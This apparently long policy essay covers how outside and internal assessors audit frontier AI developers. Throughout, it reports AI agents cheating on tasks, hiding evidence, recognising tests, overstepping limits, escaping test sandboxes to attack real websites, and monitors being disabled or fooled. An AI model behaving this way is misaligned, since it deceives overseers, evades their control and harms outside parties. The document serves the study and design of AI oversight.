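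The second number matters because monitoring often leaves out some workloads. Suppose a monitor covers 90% of a company's use of its models and catches 80% of the serious incidents there. If incidents are spread evenly, it catches 72% of them. If half occur in the other 10%, perhaps because experimental runs have fewer restrictions, it catches 40%. The company's dashboard shows 80% in both cases. Companies often first learn of such a gap when someone outside reports an incident before their own staff do. OpenAI had a monitoring gap before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. To find gaps earlier, staff can list every place where a model runs, including training and tests, and compare the list with the logs.

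Some of this work is possible only from inside. An outside assessor usually receives one or two versions shortly before release, while the developer can test checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to see when a behaviour first appeared. It can also search the training data for the cause. Anthropic's review of Mythos 5.1's training looked for signs that the model could identify what was grading it, and for lying and cheating on training tasks. Only the developer can monitor internal use continuously, unless it gives an outsider the same access.

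Monitoring can also change the company's view of the risk. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". It cited increased uncertainty after recent disclosures of how models had behaved in hacking tests.

Good internal monitoring also helps outsiders. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because a company that finds and reports overt misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether a model has improved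 or is hiding its misbehaviour requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation doesn't provide.

### Thresholds set and graded by the same company

A company that sets its own threshold can change it as its models get close to crossing it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz describes such a change to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold in 2026. The threshold had been defined by whether a model could significantly help threat actors, and is now defined by whether it can substitute for scarce experts. He considers the new threshold strictly harder to cross, and objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in one document and a revision in another.

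The difference mattered in June, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 didn't cross CB-2 but said that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that finding would have been hard to reconcile with "not crossed". The new wording is defensible, since "significant help" is vague and a threshold should track whatever prevents an attack. But if the company changes the definition without outside review, an overseer can't tell whether the new one is better or just more convenient for the company.

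Anthropic also called the June judgement much less clear than those for earlier models. It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5, and only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. It ran new tests each time, so it didn't just reuse its earlier judgement. Still, when the starting point is unclear, a series of small changes can cross a threshold without any one of them looking decisive. A company can guard against this by writing down, before testing, a result that would count as crossing it.

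Companies rely more on judgement when tests become too easy. Anthropic's formal tests couldn't rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached a higher threshold for automating AI research, so the company relied on an employee survey, according to Mowshowitz. By July, he was complaining in *Claude Opus 5*, on thezvi, that the tests of autonomous work were fully saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Staff who use a model every day know a lot about its limits, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

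Time pressure makes all of this worse and leads a company to leave work out. Anthropic says it may skip expensive work, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier. That is reasonable if Anthropic correctly identifies those models. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model, received four and reduced the scope of its work. At least 20 business days are often necessary, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Internal staff start testing earlier but face the same release date.

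### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make even a careful evaluation misleading. Its rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run reported in September 2025. Someone who tested only the final version would have missed the increase.

Newer models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier ones. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also acknowledged signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects an evaluation. In the same tests, which simulated nearly 2,000 scenarios, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. The model may be better behaved, or it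 may have recognised more of the scenarios as tests, and the score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more this distorts the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't recognise a test and 1% when it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is still 8.1%, but if it recognises 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, less than a fifth of the 10% rate that matters.

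Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives, at best, a lower bound on how often it recognizes a test. Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both how readily models distinguish tests from real use and how well they can do so. They placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants with opportunities to sabotage safety research. A model that rarely thinks about tests but could identify them if it tried is less reassuring than one that can't tell the difference.

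Developers can make tests more realistic and compare the results with how models behave in monitored real use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes adding longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of any very long-term goal. But Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote of models that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

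### How much a scoring rule can decide

Even when a test runs as planned, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

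| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Removed from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it or far above it depends only on the scoring rule, as The Decoder points out.

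Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to measure. Removing the attempts left METR without data for several long tasks, and only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based that conclusion on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

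METR published all three estimates. A company that sees its results before choosing a scoring rule can publish only the estimate that suits it. Small changes to a test can also affect the outcome. When Anthropic updated its multiple-choice virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, and both models are far above the experts' average, but if the threshold had been 0.57, each model would have been above it on one version and below it on the other. Developers should choose the scoring rule before running the test and report the results under any other rule that would change the decision.

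### An audit function inside the company

Someone has to check whether the company follows its own procedure. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Francesca Gomez and colleagues propose a unit that is separate from the teams that build and test models and reports directly to the board. They divide its work into three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | What they can't establish at this level alone | How quickly findings go out of date |
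|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reflect real behaviour; whether classifiers hold up under attack | Whether the weights are safe from theft | Quickly |
| System | Whether logging, access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | How dangerous the model is; how often attacks on its safeguards succeed | More slowly |
| Governance | Whether the right people made decisions with the right information | Whether the technical controls work | Most slowly |

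Covering all three levels guards against the abstraction errors that Brundage and colleagues warn about. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-handling policies but left known vulnerabilities unrepaired.

Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The internal head can see the most sensitive material without sending it outside, and the specialists add expertise and credibility. Auditors shouldn't review controls they recently helped design. The paper suggests annual audits for governance and more frequent ones for models. It estimates that major releases are about 110 days apart on average, so a yearly audit of models would miss most of them. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks.

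This unit could fix several of the failures above. A system-level audit could find workloads that nobody monitors, and a governance audit could establish whether managers rewrote a threshold after seeing a result. But an audit can't correct a badly chosen threshold, and auditors can't detect evaluation awareness if the company has no reliable method for doing so. The auditors also report to the board, which can ignore them and tell nobody if it prefers to release the model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance but lets them decide who provides it.

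### The Boeing comparison

Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a company's own checkers. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft, partly because they know the designs better than FAA staff do. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, and FAA officials didn't fully understand the change when they approved the aircraft.

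An AI authority that depends on a developer's tests is exposed to the same failure, because the company's staff may know about a late change that officials don't. Gomez and colleagues also argue that auditors need interviews and incident records as well as written policies, citing audits of the 737 MAX which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. The audits support that point. Gomez and colleagues also link the failures to fatal accidents, but one of the sources they cite concerns the aftermath of a January 2024 incident in which nobody died.

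Unlike Boeing, Anthropic sets the standard it applies. Boeing's employees applied the FAA's requirements, and the FAA could ground the aircraft, as it did in March 2019. No American regulator certifies frontier models. Anthropic wrote CB-2, tested its models against it and decided that they did not meet it, so it is more like a manufacturer that certifies aircraft under its own rules.

Unlike a faulty aircraft sensor, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Airlines also fly the same basic design for decades, but Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1. A regulator that copied the FAA's system for AI would first have to write its own thresholds, then require developers to report both their test results and any changes they make to a model after testing.

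## Setting the scope and access of an outside audit

A developer might claim that its new model scored below a threshold for biological weapons, that the model's safeguards hold against attack, or that nothing the company runs poses a serious risk of catastrophe. An outside auditor could check the first claim by repeating one test, but to check the last she would need to know which models the company runs, who uses them and what its monitors have recorded. The two sides should therefore agree on the claim before they negotiate access. Otherwise, the company will already have limited what the auditor can conclude.

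### Starting from the claim

An assessor who repeats a test needs a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The Frontier Model Forum admits that these are often hard to get. Assessors usually repeat only the tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

The Forum describes a holistic review for claims that the overall risk is acceptable. The assessor follows the developer's argument from the test results to the decision and looks for gaps, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Because she works from documents that describe how safeguards are meant to work, she could approve a well-reasoned argument that relies on a monitor someone has switched off.

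The Forum suggests that an assessor may only need to confirm selected results when a model is far from any dangerous threshold, and might also need to run tests of her own design when the model is near one. But the developer's own tests are usually the basis for judging that distance. An assessor who accepts that judgment is already relying on the work she is supposed to check, so she should run at least one test of her own even when the model looks harmless.

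An auditor can also agree with one claim about a company's models and dispute another. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July and the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If Anthropic had asked METR only about catastrophe, this disagreement might not have come up.

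Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Her objection is strongest for claims about what a model would try to do. An auditor can already answer factual questions, such as whether a monitor covers a particular workload or whether managers followed the release procedure.

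Once the claim concerns a company, the auditor also has to choose which of its systems to examine. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole:

- The auditor examines the flagship product while staff use a riskier internal model.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or a setting, so the system in use no longer matches the one she tested.
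- Each component is safe alone, but a program that links many steps together is not.
- The public interface is well defended, but the servers that hold the weights are exposed.

To avoid overlooking an internal model, the auditor can ask for a list of every model in use and compare it with records of how the company used its computing power. If the records show a large training run that doesn't match any model on the list, she can ask about it.

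### What each kind of access supports

| Access | What an assessor can conclude | What she still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | How it treats ordinary users; whether her own attacks get past the safeguards | What the model could do without safeguards; what other versions exist |
| Model without safeguards | What an attacker could get if the safeguards failed | That better methods wouldn't draw out more |
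| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote about cheating, holding back or being tested | That the written reasoning reflects what drives its behaviour |
| Model internals | Whether it behaves differently when she weakens its recognition of a test | That she has interpreted the internal signals correctly |
| Training data and records | Whether the company trained it on the test questions, or trained its reasoning to look harmless | That the sample is complete |
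| Monitoring records | Which workloads the monitor covered, what it flagged and how staff responded | That nothing serious went unrecorded |
| Staff | Whether people follow the written procedures | That they feel free to speak |

An assessor usually needs several of these at once. For example, the raw reasoning may show why a model gave up on a task, but it is much weaker evidence if the training records show that engineers rewarded the model for reasoning that looks innocent.

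Apollo Research (2026) argues that assessors increasingly need access to model internals to counter evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), which the model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal. This access lets an assessor alter the model's internal activity as it runs, a technique called steering, and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Apollo Research cites the evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview as an example.

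METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge whether the argument followed from the stated facts, but could not check those facts. For the section on automated research, METR also received extensive non-public data and could compare the report with it. An overseer told only that METR reviewed the report would not know about this difference.

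### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AALs proposed by Brundage and colleagues make such differences visible. Each level specifies what the auditor examines and what she has to assume.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | Main evidence | What the auditor assumes | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests of several versions, with filters on and off; raw reasoning; some documents and interviews | The company's statements are true | Abilities that need sophisticated methods to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
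| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Some access to internals; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving her | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models and training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion among several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware |
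| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware inspection; several independent teams; unannounced visits | Well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that in three weeks of testing she found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, she might report that she reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. She would also check that the model she tested is the one in use. Audits at both levels can uncover mistakes but are unlikely to uncover deliberate deception. The two higher levels are meant to detect it. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for treaties, such as a possible agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

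They recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it and it adds meaningful evidence to a company's own assessment, even though some other industries wouldn't call such limited work an audit. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At this level, auditors rely less on the company's word and look beyond a single product. A wrong conclusion about these companies could also do more harm, which justifies a higher cost. This group could be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

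Feasibility also limited what they could recommend. Writing in January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and thought AAL-4 infeasible. They call their cost estimates very uncertain, but money is unlikely to hold back the largest developers. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. Finding enough qualified people and persuading companies to share secrets will probably be harder than raising the money.

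### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer says, "Our monitoring would detect a serious violation." The auditor first makes the claim specific enough that a test could prove it false. She and the company agree that a serious violation includes an AI agent turning off a security control or sending confidential data outside the company. They also agree that detection means a staff member sees an alert within an hour, and that the claim covers every agent the company uses internally.

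At AAL-1, the auditor has three weeks. She reads the design documents, interviews the head of monitoring and receives a copy of the monitor on a test system. She writes 30 test violations, and the monitor flags all of them. A monitor that missed 10% of such violations would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time, so she can be 95% confident only that this one catches at least about 90% of violations like hers. She also has to take the company's word that the monitor covers every agent, that nobody can turn it off and that someone reads the alerts.

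At AAL-2, she can test those assumptions. She compares the monitor's logs with records of computing power to find agents the monitor doesn't cover. She plants violations in live use, while only a few managers know, and measures how long staff take to respond. She tries to disable the monitor using only the permissions an agent has. She also looks for past incidents that staff learned about from someone outside the company.

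METR and Redwood Research made some of these checks when they examined OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. The reviewers also found two settings that could turn off monitoring for new agents. An auditor testing a copy of the monitor with 30 examples would have been unlikely to find either problem.

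This review combines features of two AALs. It lasted three weeks, which is typical of AAL-1, but the reviewers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, as at AAL-2. The Straits Times reports that they assessed the system as it existed on and before 21 July, and that OpenAI was expanding it during the review. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws in its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified the repairs. An overseer would need a new test to find out whether the monitoring works now, and something closer to AAL-3 to find out whether it still works after every update.

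### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving.

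METR wrote a private report for each company. It wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR assessed what each company was doing with AI at the time, whether or not a release was planned, and designed the process so it could repeat the assessment periodically.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions an agent could carry out. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it studied them with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack its own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

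To assess motive, or whether an agent would attempt something harmful, METR collected incidents and rated how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had tried to conceal its actions. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

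Opportunity depends on whether the companies' safeguards would stop an attempt. The monitors in use caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. In a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started, a METR researcher spent weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The best models at the time needed to write out such reasoning to do hard tasks, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors as the researcher had.

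Overall, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. They couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months, so the finding is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

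### How far the pilot relied on the companies' own checks

METR tested the models' abilities itself, but much of its other evidence came from the companies. It collected incidents partly from its own tasks and partly from the companies' system cards and private reports. The companies also described their monitoring and said they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible. METR could examine incidents the companies had found and chosen to share, but was far less likely to discover ones that no company had noticed.

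Missing incidents would affect some of METR's conclusions more than others. They would probably strengthen the finding that agents could start small rogue deployments. The finding that agents couldn't make those deployments robust relies heavily on the agents' poor stealth and strategy, which METR observed directly. The absence of known attempts to gain long-term power is weaker evidence, since a company with poor monitoring might have missed them. For the same reason, a count of incidents could make the company with the best monitoring look the most dangerous.

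The terms of the pilot also limited what readers could learn. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could not veto the report, but they could redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot without METR telling anyone, provided it had not yet approved any of its non-public information for the report. Readers therefore can't rule out that another company joined and left.

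METR says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability. To maintain good relations with the companies, it contested few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and readers can judge them more easily because it disclosed these choices.

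### The access METR sought in October

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed better terms for such assessments. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. In a private interview, an employee could mention an incident missing from the official records. Timely publication also matters because METR published its pilot report on 19 May, two months after the period it covered.

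The next day, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), staff can share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic also accepts that assessors need to know how it trained its models and how its safeguards work.

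Excluding information about architecture could matter for alignment assessments. In the pilot, METR trusted monitoring partly because such information showed that the best models couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. If a later model could, a monitor that reads the written reasoning would miss much of what the model was doing. METR can test for this indirectly, as it did in the pilot, by measuring how well a model performs without written reasoning. But a poor score might only mean that the test didn't draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic could let one METR researcher examine the relevant part of the design and report only whether it allows long unwritten reasoning, which would protect most of the secret.

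An assessor can get more access without the public seeing more evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR could disclose this to readers. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another assessor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

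OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that no standards exist for what embedded assessors should be able to see, so an overseer can infer little from the word "embedded". OpenAI uses it for its November agreements with four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors well chosen but their access short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised.

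### When an audit causes harm

To measure what a model can do at its most dangerous, testers remove its safeguards and give it realistic tools. In July 2026, this led to unauthorised activity on real systems during two sets of outside cyber tests, described by OpenAI (2026) on 4 August. Britain's AI Security Institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them exactly how they could use that access. Models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the simulated network. In tests by Irregular, a security company, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated environment to the internet. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

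Both testers stopped the affected evaluations. The Institute isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Irregular added safeguards to its test environment and began work on guidance for other testers. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies high-risk tests and how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring and conditions for stopping. It also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, as it reported on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

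A test agreement should now specify which systems the agents may access and what they may do on the internet, and testers should check that fictional targets don't share names with real ones. The agreement should also set a deadline for telling the developer about a problem. The Institute identified the activity on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. That is a long time to leave others exposed if an agent has used stolen credentials or attacked a stranger's website.

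Attackers can also target assessors. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Assessors become more attractive to thieves as they hold more secrets, which is a good reason to limit what they can take away. In the summer review of OpenAI's monitoring, the reviewers used company devices that never left the premises.

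Company devices protect the developer's secrets but may let the developer see what the assessor is testing. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the assessor can't leak the model and the developer can't see or influence the tests. As of January 2026, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had tried software for this purpose, but only on small systems that weren't in production. Until such tools work for frontier models, an assessor can read confidential documents on the company's computers and keep her unused test questions on her own computer.

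## Keeping outside assessors independent

An assessor who has all the access she needs may still write a softer report than the evidence supports if she wants the developer's next contract. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. The auditors saw signs of fraud but ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client, so more access would not have helped.

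### Six decisions

Whether an assessor can afford to be honest depends largely on who makes six decisions.

| Decision | Options | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessor | The developer; a common fund or an authority; a random draw among qualified assessors | The developer drops an assessor that published bad news |
| Who pays | The developer; a pooled fund; a government; the assessor's own donors | One developer supplies much of the assessor's income, or buys other services from it |
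| Who sets the questions | The developer; both sides together; the assessor; a regulator | The scope leaves out the company's latest serious incident |
| Who chooses the staff interviewed | The developer; the assessor, from a full staff list; a random draw | Managers approved everyone she met, and nobody contradicted the documents |
| Who can redact | The developer, for any reason; the developer, for listed reasons; a neutral reader | Evidence for bad findings disappears while evidence for good ones stays |
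| Who decides on publication | The developer; the assessor, after a fixed review period; an authority | The report comes out long after the model's release, or only as a summary |

A company that gives up one of these decisions can keep its influence through another. CNBC (2026) reports that METR took no payment from OpenAI for its part in investigating the Hugging Face attack. But the investigators needed OpenAI's permission to be on site. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first let them in for two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

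Developers usually select their own assessors. The Frontier Model Forum says they may engage outsiders at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results, which leaves developers to judge when that is. CNA reports that developers worry assessors could take secrets to rivals, which is a good reason to want a say over which individuals assess them. A company could keep the right to reject people on stated security grounds, provided that the assessor may publish how many people the company rejected.

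Assessors can have financial conflicts of interest beyond their fees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may own shares in a developer, often because they used to work there and can't yet sell them, or may hope for a job there later. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. That rule deals with individuals, but an organisation can have conflicts too. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring product, Watcher, while Apollo was assessing that developer's monitors, taking one employee off the project wouldn't remove the conflict.

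The pressure on an assessor can be written in the same way as a company's decision to disclose. Let L be what an honest bad report costs her in lost work, q the chance that someone exposes a false report, and R what she loses if that happens. If she cares only about money, she reports honestly when

L < q × R.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an unfavorable report cuts an assessor's chance of keeping a $2 million contract from 90% to 50%. Her expected loss from filing it, L, is then $0.8 million. If being caught hiding bad findings would cost her $4 million, the chance of being caught, q, has to exceed 0.2 to deter her. An overseer could pay for enough re-checks to raise q above 0.2, or could have someone other than the developer select and pay her. The second option would bring L close to zero, so even occasional re-checks would be enough.

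### The trial in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution control in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe a two-year trial that they ran with Gujarat's environmental regulator. Each large polluting plant there already had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor that it hired and paid itself.

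The researchers randomly chose 233 of the trial's 473 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system, plants were randomly assigned an auditor instead of choosing their own, and a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

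The old system was badly corrupted. For particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the legal limit, when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings wrongly showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

Many of the same auditing firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so incompetence can't explain most of the false chimney readings. Whether the firms reported what they measured depended on who had hired them and whether anyone would recheck their readings.

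Pollution from the plants also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters. Their operators had reason to fear an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to close. Where nobody has that power, better auditing might make reports more accurate without reducing pollution.

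The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. In the inequality, random assignment and central payment reduced L, while the re-checks raised q. An overseer of AI who copies only the central fund shouldn't expect the full 80%.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment carries over most easily. Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would both select and pay assessors. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting attempts to interfere with them. However, the proposal relies on the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, and the Forum's members are the companies being assessed. If they could jointly block an assessor, a tough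 assessor would risk losing work with all of them rather than just one.

A second assessor can re-check the facts in the first one's work if the records exist, by confirming which version of a model was tested, rerunning a sample of the tasks and recounting the results. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that contracts should secure those records, so that a client can find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected its tests. Anthropic was able to look for such cases in 2026 by reviewing more than 141,000 past runs of hacking tests, and it found three in which its models had reached real systems.

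Judgements are harder to re-check than measurements. An engineer with a second instrument can show that an auditor misreported a chimney's emissions, but two honest assessors can read the same transcripts and disagree about whether a model was scheming. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would therefore be risky in AI. The fund would have no true value to compare a judgement against, so it would have to reward agreement with another assessor. Assessors could then earn the bonus most safely by saying what everyone expects.

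Cost limits re-checking as well. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that running a single hacking benchmark, ExploitBench, costs tens of thousands of dollars for some agents, before counting the engineers' time. They add that evaluators now struggle to read everything agents write. The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to use other AI agents to search the records. If the first assessor and the re-checker use the same model for this reading, they may miss the same things.

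Random assignment is the hardest part to carry over because it needs a large pool of assessors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and the six people it has placed at Anthropic are equal to more than a tenth of that number. The same few organizations also appear repeatedly. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, as the independent labs it had worked with. METR and Apollo were also among the four assessors OpenAI chose in November 2026.

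The pool is even smaller for any particular job. Suppose five groups can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If two recently worked for the developer and a third is busy with a rival, a lottery has only two groups to choose from. Specialists can't cover for each other either, since a group that is good at attacking safeguards may know little about virology. The same shortage limits rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie also recommend.

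When there are few assessors, one assessor's mistake can also affect several developers at once. SC Media reports that Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed in the summer of 2026 to the same issue in one of its test scenarios. A client that wanted a second opinion would have needed another assessor with its own test environment.

Until the pool of assessors grows, an overseer can randomise parts of the audit other than the choice of assessor. The developer and the assessor could agree on which organisation does the audit, and the overseer could then randomly select which employees the assessor interviews, which weeks of monitoring records she reads and which claims a second team re-checks. This requires no extra assessors. It would remove some of the developer's power to steer an audit, though the developer could still choose the auditor.

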